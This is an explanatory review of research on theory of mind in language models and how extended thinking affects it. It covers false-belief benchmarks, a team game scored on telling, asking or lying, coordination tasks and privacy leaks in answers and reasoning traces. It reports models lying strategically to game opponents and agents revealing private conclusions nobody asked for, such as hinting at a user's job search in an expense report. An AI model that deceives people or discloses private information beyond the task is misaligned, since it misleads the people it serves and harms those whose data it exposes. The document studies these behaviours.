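| o1, medium | 96.0 | 45.5 | 70.8 | 0.415 | 1.64 |
| o1, high | 97.0 | 49.0 | 73.0 | 0.460 | 1.86 |

With more reasoning effort, o3-mini apparently became more likely to say that a character holds an outdated belief, whether or not the character had seen the object move. This trade-off between accuracy on false-belief and true-belief stories is avoidable. In *CogBattery* (2026), a set of psychological tests for people and models, people answered 98.3% of false-belief stories and 98.8% of true-belief stories correctly.

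The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which measures separately how well someone distinguishes two kinds of case and how readily they give a particular response. A plain accuracy score mixes the two. Here the response is "holds the outdated belief", which is a hit for a false-belief story and a false alarm for a true-belief story. The hit rate, H, is therefore the false-belief accuracy. If every true-belief error names the outdated location, the false-alarm rate, F, is one minus the true-belief accuracy. At low effort, o3-mini has H = 0.625 and F = 0.345.

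H − F is the simpler measure of how well a model tells the stories apart. It contains the same information as the average, which equals ½ + (H − F)/2 when there are equal numbers of both kinds of question. For o3-mini, H − F stays near 0.28 as effort increases, so by this measure extra effort did not help the model distinguish the stories.

This measure suits a model that either recognises which kind of story it has or guesses. Suppose it recognises a fraction p of the stories and answers those correctly. On the rest, it says "outdated" with probability g. Then

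H = p + (1 − p)g and F = (1 − p)g, so H − F = p

On this account, o3-mini recognised about 28% of the stories at every effort level, and only its guesses changed. It guessed "outdated" 48% of the time at low effort, 87% at medium and 99% at high.

The other measure is d′, pronounced "d-prime":

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. The formula is based on the assumption that every story gives the model some evidence that the character's belief is outdated, usually more in false-belief stories than in true-belief ones. The evidence is assumed to follow a normal curve for each type of story, with both curves equally wide, and the model answers "outdated" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both H and F but leaves d′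 unchanged, because d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves.

By this measure, o3-mini became much better at telling the stories apart, with d′ rising from 0.72 to 2.01. The two measures give different results because d′ gives much more weight to improvements near 100%. If high effort had only lowered o3-mini's threshold, a false-alarm rate of 71.5% should have come with a hit rate of about 90%. The scores move in half-point steps, which suggests 200 questions of each kind. With that many questions, a 90% hit rate would mean about 20 missed false-belief questions, but the model missed only one.

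The exact value of d′ at high effort depends heavily on that one miss. It would be 1.76 with two misses and 1.39 with five. Even 1.39 is nearly twice the low-effort value, so the rise is not due to a single lucky answer. This calculation does assume that the two normal curves describe the model reasonably well.

Kim and colleagues' data cannot show which description is right, because they include only one pair of H and F for each effort level. A researcher could keep the effort fixed and vary the instructions to make the model more or less willing to say "outdated". As the model becomes more willing, H and F should rise together, along a straight line if it either recognises a story or guesses, and along a curve if it weighs evidence against a threshold.

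The results for o1 are almost the reverse. H − F rises from 0.355 to 0.46, while d′ falls from 1.84 to 1.64 and then rises to 1.86. High effort cut o1's false alarms by 12 points and its hits by 1.5 points, which under the threshold account reflects little more than a somewhat higher threshold. Effort therefore helps only o1 when measured by H − F and only o3-mini when measured by d′. On either measure, o3-mini also became much more inclined to answer "outdated".

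### What the true-belief errors were

This analysis assumes that a wrong answer to a true-belief question names the outdated location. Kim and colleagues report only accuracy, so some wrong answers may have named a third location or been in the wrong format, for example. Format problems alone probably don't explain o3-mini's high-effort score, since it got 99.5% of the false-belief questions right.

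The answer key is a more serious concern. You et al. checked ToMi's second-order questions with a program that works out each character's belief from a record of events. The program agreed with all 550 official answers to questions that ToMi marks as requiring theory of mind, but with only 68.0% of the other 1,448, apparently because ToMi's labels are inconsistent. If ParaphrasedToMi inherited these labels, a model that reasoned perfectly would lose marks mainly on true-belief questions.

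Faulty labels could explain part of the trade-off, but not all of it. At high effort, o3-mini was marked wrong on 71.5% of the true-belief questions. If 32% of all true-belief questions have the wrong official answer, then even if o3-mini was marked wrong on every one of those, it also failed at least 58% of the correctly labeled questions (39.5 of every 68).

### More reasoning, or more useful reasoning?

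A similar shift appears when non-reasoning models are prompted to think step by step. Kim and colleagues tested four such models, and the table below gives each one's result without the prompt and then with it.

| Model | False belief (%) | True belief (%) | H − F | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5, 76.0 | 80.5, 58.0 | 0.190, 0.340 | 0.57, 0.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.5, 66.5 | 70.0, 62.5 | 0.145, 0.290 | 0.39, 0.74 |
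| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43.5, 70.5 | 66.0, 46.0 | 0.095, 0.165 | 0.25, 0.44 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 39.0, 63.0 | 75.5, 72.5 | 0.145, 0.355 | 0.41, 0.93 |

All four models became more likely to say that a belief was outdated, and their true-belief accuracy fell. But here both measures also improved for every model. With the weights fixed, writing some reasoning instead of answering directly seems to help these models tell the two kinds of story apart. The evidence that a reasoning model gains from thinking longer is much weaker.

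The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than its length. Kim and colleagues developed thought-tracing, a method in which a model goes through a story step by step and works out what one character has seen. At each step, it also writes several hypotheses about the character's thoughts and gives more weight to those that best explain what the character does next. The model then answers the question using both the story and these notes.

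Thought-tracing raised Llama 3.3 70B from 44.5% to 62.0% on false beliefs and from 70.0% to 80.5% on true beliefs. It also improved Qwen 2.5 72B on both. GPT-4o with thought-tracing averaged 76.0%, above o1's best of 73.0%, while generating significantly fewer tokens than o1 at medium or high effort.

Working out what the character had seen was the most useful part of the method. Removing this step lowered average accuracy on ParaphrasedToMi by 16.2 points for GPT-4o, 12.8 for Llama and 19.5 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Giving all the hypotheses equal weight lowered the same models' accuracy by 1.8 to 4.3 points.

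## What happens when a model must act on what others know?

Most of the tests described so far direct the model to the belief that matters, for example by asking where Sally will look for her marble. In ordinary life, people often get no such prompt. They have to notice that a colleague missed a change of plan, then decide whether it is worth telling them. Ackerman (2026) compares models with and without thinking in a game that requires this sort of decision.

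### The rules of the game

The model plays as A, usually with B as its teammate and C and D as opponents. The players start in a room with several containers, such as a bag, a box and a basket. They may then leave and re-enter the room, or move objects between containers. Nobody can see inside a container, but everyone in the room sees when an object is put in or taken out. A player outside the room learns only who enters or leaves.

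The scenario ends with an announcement of which player will be asked about which container. A correct answer earns that player's team one point. Before the question, the model takes one action. It can Ask or Tell any player what a container holds, or it can Pass. Asking and telling each carry a half-point penalty, but passing does not. Only the two players involved hear an exchange, and nobody has to tell the truth.

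In one scenario, all four players are in the room. B puts an apple in the bag and leaves. D moves the apple to the box and puts a ball in the bag. B will later have to say what is in the bag. B still believes it is the apple, so the model should tell B about the ball. Telling B takes away half a point, but a correct answer adds one. If D had left the apple in the bag, B would have answered correctly without help, and telling B would have wasted half a point.

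| A's action | Points if B's belief is now false | Points if B's belief is still true |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0 | 1 |
| Tell B the real contents | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ask B | −0.5 | 0.5 |

More generally, suppose B would answer correctly with probability q if left alone. Passing earns q points on average, and a truthful Tell earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 if B believes it. Telling therefore scores higher only when q is below ½, so the model can't choose well without estimating what B believes.

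### The four conditions

Ackerman groups the scenarios into four conditions. Some scenarios count towards more than one.

| Condition | Who must answer | When to pass | When to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self Knowledge | The model | It is still in the room | It has left while others stayed: Ask the teammate |
| Teammate Knowledge | The teammate | The teammate is still in the room | The teammate has left and the contents have changed: Tell |
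| True vs False Belief | The teammate | The teammate has left but the contents are the same | The teammate has left and the contents have changed: Tell |
| Teammate vs Opponent | Any of them | An opponent must answer | The model or its teammate must answer and lacks the right information: Ask or Tell |

A model can get every Teammate Knowledge scenario right without inferring what B believes, by telling B the contents whenever B is outside the room. The same rule scores only 50% on True vs False Belief, because B is always outside. To do better, the model has to track whether anything happened to the container after B left.

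The correct answer is less clear in Self Knowledge. Asking a truthful teammate is worth half a point, while passing has an expected value equal to the probability that the object is still where the model last saw it. The rules don't give that probability, so counting Ask as correct assumes that it is below ½.

Lying raises a similar problem. If an opponent is about to answer correctly, passing lets the other team gain a point. If the model lies, its team loses half a point, but the opponent doesn't score if they believe the lie. Lying is therefore worthwhile only if the opponent is more likely than not to believe a message from the other team. Ackerman scores strategic deception separately, based on whether the model lies to opponents who believe the truth and passes when they are already wrong. In Teammate vs Opponent, passing is always acceptable because the opponent is either already wrong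 or in the room watching.

### How the experiment worked

Ackerman tested 28 models and ten people on 26 scenarios, each shown ten times. Any fixed answer, such as always passing, scores 50%. Random guessing would score much lower, because a Tell has to name the right player, container and object. A model can score below 50% by telling the wrong person or asking when it already knows.

To check whether the models had seen the game before, Ackerman searched four open training corpora, totaling about 4.6 trillion tokens, for twelve distinctive phrases from the instructions and scenarios. Six never appeared, and most of the others were rare, though the ordinary phrase "leaves the room" appeared more than 300,000 times. The wording was probably new to the models, although the closed models' developers do not publish their training data. The basic plot is not new, since in the Sally-Anne test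 Sally also leaves the room before Anne moves her marble.

Non-thinking models had to reply with only an action. This prevented the leakage found in the mathematics tests, where models with thinking turned off did their working in the answer. In a reply such as "Tell(B, bag, ball)", the first word commits the model to telling rather than passing. The model chooses that word in a single pass after reading the scenario, and later passes can only fill in the player, the container and the object. Any reasoning about whether B needs the information must therefore happen before the model writes its first token.

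### Results with and without thinking

Without thinking, 22 models averaged 51.9% on Self Knowledge, 68.1% on Teammate Knowledge and 54.6% on Teammate vs Opponent. Only the Teammate Knowledge average was clearly above the 50% a model would score by always giving the same answer. That average was similar on two further sets of scenarios with different sequences of events, at 70.2% and 67.1%.

The best thinking models had near-perfect scores. The human participants did well in all four conditions. Thinking models in general did well in the conditions about other players, largely because they avoided needless Tells, and some matched the human participants on Self Knowledge. Thinking models were also much better at strategic deception, though the most recent ones lied less often than their predecessors.

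Ackerman reports that models released before mid-2025 fail every task, and that newer ones reach human level at modelling what others know. Individual results fit this pattern less neatly. The scores below, in per cent, are for seven of the more capable models without thinking, from oldest to newest.

| Model | Self Knowledge | Teammate Knowledge | True vs False Belief | Teammate vs Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
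| GPT-4o | 62.5 | 90.0 | 63.3 | 77.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0 | 76.7 | 53.3 | 47.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 60.0 | 83.3 | 58.3 | 54.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.0 | 86.7 | 60.0 | 68.0 |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 50.0 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0 | 91.7 | 56.7 | 48.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.0 | 98.3 | 60.0 | 54.0 |

GPT-4o, released in 2024, was right in 54 of its 60 Teammate Knowledge trials and scored only a point below GPT-5.2-chat on Teammate vs Opponent. Ackerman's own follow-up experiments include it among the models with "at least partial" success. The broader claim of failure on every task therefore makes sense only if failing means falling short of human-level performance.

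The rule of telling anyone who has left the room may explain much of this. A model that followed it would score high on Teammate Knowledge and about 50% on True vs False Belief. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6, which is almost two years newer, both roughly fit this pattern. Of these seven models, only GPT-5.2-chat did well on both.

Some newer models also did badly on the easier condition. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 48.3% on Teammate Knowledge, far below V3.1, and Qwen3-Next-80B scored 38.3%. Both came out after mid-2025, so release date doesn't reliably predict how a particular model will do without thinking, even if newer models do better on average.

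The newest models in the experiment belong to Anthropic's Claude 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 series. The experiment did not include Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol, which You and colleagues tested on HopToM's nested beliefs. One model had already reached 98.3% on True vs False Belief without thinking, so later models may not need to think to do well.

### Making somebody believe something

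In Ackerman's game, the model takes a single action, and the best action is often to do nothing. Other tests require a longer plan. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) uses "planning theory of mind" to mean the ability to plan how to change what somebody thinks, rather than predict what they will do.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having models move people and objects between rooms rather than persuade anyone through conversation. The model receives a list of goals, such as that Olivia believes the laptop is in the break room, that she is in the cafeteria, and that the laptop is in reception. One solution is to bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and only then move the laptop to reception.

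For each task, the researchers also generated a story in which the goals come true and asked the model ordinary questions about it. The model passed this version only if it answered every question correctly. The table shows results for the 440 tasks that involve false beliefs.

| | Answered every question (%) | Achieved the goals by acting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10.0 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.3 | 0.0 |
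| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9 | 36.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7 | 47.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1 | 33.6 |
| GPT-5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| People | not tested | 54.8 |

Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could usually say what the characters believed but often failed to bring those beliefs about. Ordinary difficulty with planning could account for a good part of this gap, because a plan also has to achieve all its goals at once, and success rates fell as Slater and colleagues added more goals. The failures therefore don't necessarily mean that the models didn't use what they knew about the characters.

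GPT-5 did about equally well on both versions, but it did not succeed on the same tasks. It achieved the goals in 74 of the 102 tasks whose questions it had failed. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents may make them better at problems presented as actions. GPT-5 may also have found simpler ways to produce a belief than the story's sequence of events.

The comparison with people is imperfect. In a pilot, people did unexpectedly badly with a text version similar to the one the models used, so the 40 participants in the main study moved characters around on a screen instead. These participants had also passed two practice tasks.

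These results show little about what thinking contributes. The models could use up to 4,096 reasoning tokens per step, but none was also tested with thinking turned off. The two Haiku models, which have no thinking mode, almost never achieved the goals, but they were also the oldest models and among the smallest.

### Knowing without acting, and acting without knowing

The gap between answering and acting looks even larger in *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026), where two to four AI agents share a simulated household. Each agent has private information, can send only a few messages, and cannot enter some rooms. For example, the agents might have to put a picture frame on a particular cabinet when only one of them knows which cabinet. At the end, the researchers also ask the agents what their teammates know.

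On the harder half of the benchmark, none of the seven models completed any task in all three attempts, while their average score on the belief questions was 45.0%. The belief score is an average over single attempts, and by that standard the models completed about 5% of the hard tasks. The gap is still large, but requiring three successes in a row made a score of 0% likely. With a 5% success rate and independent attempts, a model would succeed three times in a row on about one task in 8,000.

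The gap disappears on the standard half of the benchmark, where the models on average completed about 19% of tasks and answered about 19% of belief questions correctly. Gemini-Pro did better on the tasks (39.2%) than on the questions (27.5%).

The way Juneja and colleagues made the hard tasks may help explain the difference. They had an AI agent write new tasks based on examples, and current models had failed to complete 90% of the examples for the hard set, compared with 80% for the standard set. This selects for tasks that are hard to carry out, but not for hard belief questions. The hard set is therefore good evidence that models can know something about a teammate and still fail to coordinate, but weaker evidence about how often that happens.

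The failures seem to involve information more than moving around the house. Juneja and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could complete when each had everyone's private information, and they classed 37 of the 40 failures they examined as problems of coordinating who knew what. In one, the only agent with information about which cabinet was right spent 15 turns on other jobs before mentioning it. By then, a teammate had guessed the wrong cabinet and sent another agent to put the frame there. Models in Ackerman's game often gave teammates information those teammates already had, whereas this agent delayed sharing information its teammates needed, so a general tendency to share information can't explain both mistakes.

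Reasoning models showed almost the opposite pattern in *Decrypto*. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) adapts a board game about secret codes. Alice and Bob share four secret keywords, such as star, jazz, thunder and plane. Each turn, Alice receives a three-digit code that stands for three of the keywords and gives a hint for each one. Bob and Eve both hear the hints and try to guess the code, but Eve doesn't know the keywords. Alice therefore has to give hints that are clear to Bob but not to Eve.

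At certain points, the researchers paused to ask models about players' beliefs. For example, they showed a model playing Eve the real keywords, then asked what another player in Eve's position would have thought the keywords were before seeing them. The lenient version of this question counts any answer other than the real keywords as correct. Llama 3.1 70B, an older non-reasoning model, scored slightly higher on it than Claude 3.7 with thinking and OpenAI's o1. On the strict version, the answer had to match the model's own earlier guess as Eve, and no model scored above 10%.

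The researchers also asked models playing Alice to predict Eve's guess. All except Llama predicted that Eve would get the code right on nearly every turn, although she did so only about 52% of the time. They predicted this even on the first turn, when Eve has no information and must choose from 24 equally likely codes. However, Llama's predictions of Eve's exact guess were less accurate than the other models'.

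When Lupu and colleagues had models play instead, the reasoning models often did well. The researchers replayed ten games in which people had played Alice and Bob against Llama as Eve, this time with various models as Eve or Bob. As Eve, DeepSeek-R1 intercepted an average of 15 codes and Claude 3.7 intercepted 14, compared with 10 for GPT-4o and 8.3 for Llama. As Bob, Claude 3.7 misunderstood its human partner 12.7 times, close to the human figure of 11, while GPT-4o did so 17.3 times. R1 did no better than Llama, with 18.7 misunderstandings each.

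Claude 3.7 with thinking was worse than Llama at some explicit belief questions but much better at understanding a human partner's hints. This is a reason not to treat the poor answers about beliefs as a general loss of theory of mind. The evidence is limited, because it comes from only ten games and compares different models. Playing well also requires a good grasp of word associations, so the game results don't isolate theory of mind.

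### Coordinating without communication

Only one of these other tests varies whether the model reasons in writing. In *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model, each with a profession, must choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. In one example, a tailor and a surgeon choose from "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches".

The best choice depends on who knows what. If both know the other's profession, "stitches" suits them both. If the tailor knows about the surgeon but the surgeon doesn't know about the tailor, the tailor should expect the surgeon to choose "scalpel" and choose it too. If neither knows the other's profession, the researchers expect both to choose "bicycle", the one word unrelated to either job.

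Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models with three prompts. They asked for the word alone, for step-by-step reasoning, or for reasoning specifically about what the other player knew. With all three prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word almost every time when at least one player knew the other's profession. When only one player knew, most other models succeeded in about 20% to 30% of games. This is only somewhat better than chance, since two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word about 6% of the time.

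When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless prompted to consider the other player's knowledge. Most other models almost always failed with the two more general prompts and succeeded in 10% to 30% of games with the more specific one. Players usually failed by choosing the word associated with their own profession, which the other player had no reason to expect.

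Across the three situations, written reasoning tended to reduce matches on words other than the expected one, but it reliably increased matches on the expected word only in the most capable models. Any match wins the game, so reasoning could make a weaker pair of players less successful overall. In many failed games, the models correctly described what both players knew but still chose different words.

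The prompts are an imperfect way to turn thinking on and off. Rocca and colleagues used each model's default settings, so Gemini 3.1 Pro, a reasoning model, may have thought before answering even when the prompt asked only for a word. Its near-perfect scores with that prompt therefore don't show that it can do the task in a single pass. The researchers also ran only ten games for each combination of model, situation and prompt, so one game changes a score by ten percentage points.

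## When does thinking stop a model from telling too much?

In Ackerman's game, thinking helped most when the right move was to say nothing. Among the models that played both with and without thinking, the biggest difference was in needless Tells, which give information to a teammate who already believes the truth or give true information to an opponent. Without thinking, the models tended to tell whoever was about to answer, whether or not this helped their team.

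Claude Opus 4.6 made this mistake in a very simple scenario. All four players are in the room when C puts an orange in the bag. B leaves, then C leaves, and nobody touches the bag again. B, the model's teammate, will have to say what is in it. Without thinking, Opus 4.6 tells B about the orange, which wastes half a point. With thinking, it starts with the same idea, writing that it needs to help B answer correctly, but then rereads the scenario, notes that B saw the orange go in, and passes to save the points.

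In the trace, the model works out what B believes and abandons its first plan. Either step could have helped, but one example can't show which was missing when the model answered directly.

### Present or absent

Opus 4.6 doesn't have a general problem with passing. Without thinking, it scored 98.3% on Teammate Knowledge and 60.0% on True vs False Belief, which is enough to work out roughly when it passes.

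The Teammate Knowledge and True vs False Belief conditions each have 60 trials. Tell is the correct action in 30 of these, and the same 30 appear in both conditions. Pass is correct in the other 30, because B is still in the room (Teammate Knowledge) or is away but has a true belief (True vs False Belief).

Let t be the number of correct Tells, p₁ the number of correct passes with B in the room, and p₂ the number of correct passes with B away. Then

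t + p₁ = 59 and t + p₂ = 36

If Opus 4.6 always told when it should have (t = 30), it passed in 29 of 30 trials with B in the room (97%) but in only 6 of 30 with B away (20%). The only other possibility is that it missed one Tell, which would make the figures 30 and 7. Either way, it passed 23 fewer times when B was away, although B needed no help in any of these trials.

A rule of always telling anyone who has left the room would produce nearly the same scores, 100% and 50%, because absence reliably signals a false belief only in Teammate Knowledge. Opus 4.6 occasionally breaks this rule, passing six or seven times when B is away.

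Opus 4.6 might instead be telling B in order to remove doubt, because someone outside the room can't be certain that nobody has moved the orange. But B's best guess is already correct, so removing that doubt isn't worth half a point.

Other models show the same pattern less strongly. Gemini 3 Flash passed 21 fewer times when B was away, and GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each passed 14 to 16 fewer times.

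GPT-5.2-chat is the exception, scoring 98.3% on both conditions even without thinking. It passed in at least 29 of the 30 trials where B was away but still had a true belief, and told B in at least 29 of the 30 where B had a false belief, so its high score didn't come from passing more often.

### Opponents and lies

The Teammate vs Opponent scores suggest that some models apply the "absent, so tell" rule to everyone, including the other team. The table shows how many of the condition's 100 trials a model would get right if it never asked for information and followed the rule either for everyone or only for its teammate. The models discussed below probably never ask, since each scored exactly 50% on Self Knowledge.

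| Situation and correct action | Trials | Rule for everyone | Rule for teammate only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teammate is away and wrong: Tell | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Model is away and must answer: Ask | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Opponent is away and wrong: Pass or lie | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Opponent is in the room: Pass | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 80 |

Opus 4.6 scored 54% and Gemini 3 Flash 48%, close to the score expected from applying the rule to everyone. GPT-5.2-chat scored 78%, close to the other expected score. Different combinations of mistakes could produce the same scores, so this evidence is only suggestive, but it fits Ackerman's finding that models without thinking often tell opponents things the models would do better to withhold.

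Deceiving an opponent well also requires keeping quiet at times, since a model should pass when the opponent is already wrong. On Ackerman's measure of strategic deception, 22 models averaged 18.9% without thinking. A model that always passed would have scored 50%, so besides failing to lie, these models often failed to pass when they should have, and probably corrected opponents who were about to give a wrong answer.

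With thinking, models lied to opponents more often, and the better models were more selective about when they lied. The newest versions lied less than earlier ones, which Ackerman thinks may reflect developers' efforts to shape their models' character. A low rate of lying is therefore hard to interpret, because a model may fail to recognize that a lie would help its team, or may recognize this and decline to lie.

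### From the game to private information

A model that handles somebody's medical records or emails has to decide what to leave out. Researchers usually judge these decisions by contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that information should flow in ways that fit the setting where it was shared. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. For example, a patient's medication history can properly go to a doctor but not to a travel website.

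A privacy breach is harmful because it reveals something the listener doesn't know, such as somebody's medication to a travel website, whereas a needless Tell is wasteful because the listener already knows, as B does about the orange. A model that tracked everyone's beliefs perfectly and told people whatever they were missing would be an excellent teammate, but it would also reveal secrets. Telling an opponent something in the game is closer to a privacy breach, since opponents can benefit from information they shouldn't get. But in the game the model is told who its opponents are, whereas a model handling private data has to judge what the setting allows, and reasonable people may disagree about that.

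The consequences also differ, since a needless Tell loses half a point while disclosures can accumulate. Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) quotes results from a benchmark of personal memories, in which GPT-5's violations rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. Running the same prompt five times raised them to 25.1%, because the model revealed different details each time.

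A privacy failure is therefore not necessarily a failure of theory of mind. Both kinds of mistake may reflect a model's tendency to pass on information because it seems helpful.

This tendency is easiest to see when nobody asks for the private information. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant preparing an expense report for a user's manager. The assistant finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact entry showing that the guest recruits for a competitor, and a search about non-compete agreements. It infers that the user may be looking for another job and puts this in the report.

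Qiao and colleagues built 1,000 tasks in which a model could reach a sensitive conclusion only by combining several records, and didn't need that conclusion to complete the task. With reasoning turned off, six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average but revealed the conclusion in 88.6% of their answers. Four of the models also ran with reasoning on and still revealed it in 81.4%, so thinking didn't prevent most of this oversharing. Because the researchers designed the tasks to make such leaks possible, these figures don't measure how often leaks happen in ordinary use.

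### Leaks in the answer

*Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. In one test, a model had a made-up person's profile and a task such as booking a restaurant table, and someone asked it for one item from the profile. In the other, the model carried out tasks on simulated websites.

In the test where someone asked for a particular item, six of the eight reasoning models protected private information less well than their non-reasoning counterparts. In the test where the models carried out tasks on websites, seven of the eight protected it better, though sometimes by only a percentage point.

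In the first test, the reasoning models seem to have become more likely to share information in general. All eight also shared more of the information they were supposed to share. For example, s1.1, a reasoning model based on Qwen2.5-32B, shared 86% of the appropriate items, compared with 55% for the ordinary model. But its privacy score, the percentage of cases with no improper disclosure, was 68%, compared with 95% for the ordinary model. Because the reasoning and ordinary models were trained differently, these results combine the effects of training and thinking.

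Green and colleagues also varied how much three reasoning models thought while keeping the weights fixed. If a model started to end its thinking early, the software replaced the closing marker with a phrase such as "But, wait". Raising the thinking budget from 175 to 1,050 tokens increased the privacy score of the answers by an average of 9.85 points. But two of the models shared less of the information they should have shared, by 7.8 and 3.5 points, while the third changed little on this measure.

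This seems to be partly general caution. Green and colleagues suggest that the inserted phrases make a model doubt its earlier decision to share, whether or not that decision was right. The best thinking models in Ackerman's game were more selective, withholding needless information but still telling teammates what they needed to know.

Thinking can also make a model share more details, both appropriate and inappropriate. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) had two models converse, with one acting for a user, for example by contacting a landlord or a psychiatrist. The user's profile contained about 147 personal details, only some of them appropriate to share. Over six turns, Qwen3-8B with thinking revealed 2.2% of the inappropriate details, up from 1.8% without it, and 33.0% of the details the task needed, up from 27.8%.

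Both rates rose by about a fifth, so Qwen3-8B does not seem to have become worse at choosing what to share. Sharma and colleagues conclude that thinking models consistently leak more, but the difference is only 0.4 percentage points for both Qwen3-8B and the one other pair they compared. The study also relied on language models to detect disclosures and decide which were inappropriate.

By contrast, Qwen3-8B leaked less with thinking on when it had explicit instructions to keep records confidential. Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, gave models made-up personal records and had one person request information about another. Qwen3-8B's answers leaked protected information in 55% of cases with thinking off and 42% with it on. Perhaps thinking gave the model a chance to apply the rule. But Apertus 8B, an open Swiss model, leaked more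 with thinking on under the same rule, so an explicit rule isn't always enough for thinking to reduce leaks.

### Leaks in the reasoning trace

These figures count only private information in the model's answer. The trace can also contain private information, and whether that matters depends on who can read it. Some services show the trace to users, and others may keep it in logs or return it in later turns of a conversation. The table adds leaks in the trace to Otroshi Shahreza's results, as percentages of replies.

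| Model | Answer, thinking off | Answer, thinking on | Answer or trace, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 55 | 42 | 65 |
| Apertus 8B | 69 | 79 | 87 |

Thinking made Qwen3-8B better at protecting privacy when its trace was hidden, but worse when others could read it. The difference was even larger for the reasoning version of Olmo 3.1 32B, which rarely leaked anything in its answers but exposed protected records in half of its replies when the traces were included.

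More thinking gives a model more opportunities to write down private details. In Green and colleagues' experiment, a longer thinking budget made answers more private but increased the share of traces containing private data by an average of 12.35 points. In about three quarters of the 100 trace leaks the researchers examined, the model simply repeated the data. For example, a model asked for a user's age would write it down before considering whether to share it.

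Leaks in answers had more varied causes. The most common, at 39.8%, was misunderstanding what the task or setting required. In another 10.9%, the model treated the request itself as reason enough to answer.

Sometimes a model correctly decided to withhold information but then revealed it by reasoning again in its answer. In one case, a restaurant booking didn't require the user's age. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned that it should withhold the age and refused to answer. It then started reasoning again in the visible answer, where it mentioned that the user was 41, and refused a second time. Repeated reasoning of this kind accounted for 9.4% of the answer leaks.

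Telling models to keep private details out of their traces did little. Green and colleagues asked models to write placeholders such as "name" or "address" instead of the real details. DeepSeek-R1 used one in only 5.4% of its traces, and the other reasoning models did so in about 1% or fewer. Otroshi Shahreza also found that an instruction not to repeat personal data did not significantly reduce trace-only leaks. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (2026) presents a method meant to make reasoning easier to control and so protect users' privacy.

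When Green and colleagues automatically replaced private data in the traces with placeholders before the models answered, privacy improved by an average of 3.1 points, but the models shared 8.1 points less of the information they should have shared. A model may not need to write down somebody's age to decide whether to reveal it, but it does need the age if it decides to reveal it.

### What the model thinks about

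A model can think at length about a task without considering whether it should share the information it has. *Privacy in Action* (2025) tested this with PrivacyLens, a benchmark in which a model acts for a user, for instance by drafting an email. When asked directly, the model correctly judged private information to be sensitive 98.0% of the time, but it leaked private details in 33.1% of cases when it acted. The prompt included an instruction to respect privacy, but in the cases that leaked, the model's written reasoning rarely mentioned privacy and was mostly about finishing the task.

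More specific instructions had a much larger effect than thinking alone. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) told models to decide whether sharing each personal detail was necessary, helpful, optional or inappropriate. Lan's dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), gives the PrivacyLens results. The table shows the percentage of cases in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet's actions leaked sensitive information.

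| | Ordinary prompt | Told to consider each detail |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 30.4 | 23.1 |
| Thinking on | 32.0 | 20.1 |

With the ordinary prompt, thinking changed the leak rate by only 1.6 points, or about eight of the 493 cases in PrivacyLens. The longer instructions lowered the leak rate by 7.3 points without thinking and by 11.9 points with it. These instructions also required the model to write out its reasoning, so it reasoned before acting even with thinking off.

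The instructions began with a warning that it was critical not to share inappropriate data, which may account for part of the improvement. They also made most of the models tested slightly less helpful. But the loss of helpfulness doesn't explain the whole effect, because leaks became less common even among responses a judge rated helpful. For Claude with thinking on, the leak rate in those responses fell from 34.6% to 22.6%.

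Suleymanov, Rajabov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Refusal*, also found that the effect of thinking depended on what it was used for. Their questions invited models to reveal or invent sensitive things about people, or to repeat dangerous falsehoods. Thinking made such content more likely in ordinary answers, apparently because it led to further inferences, but it helped when the model's task was to edit sensitive content out.

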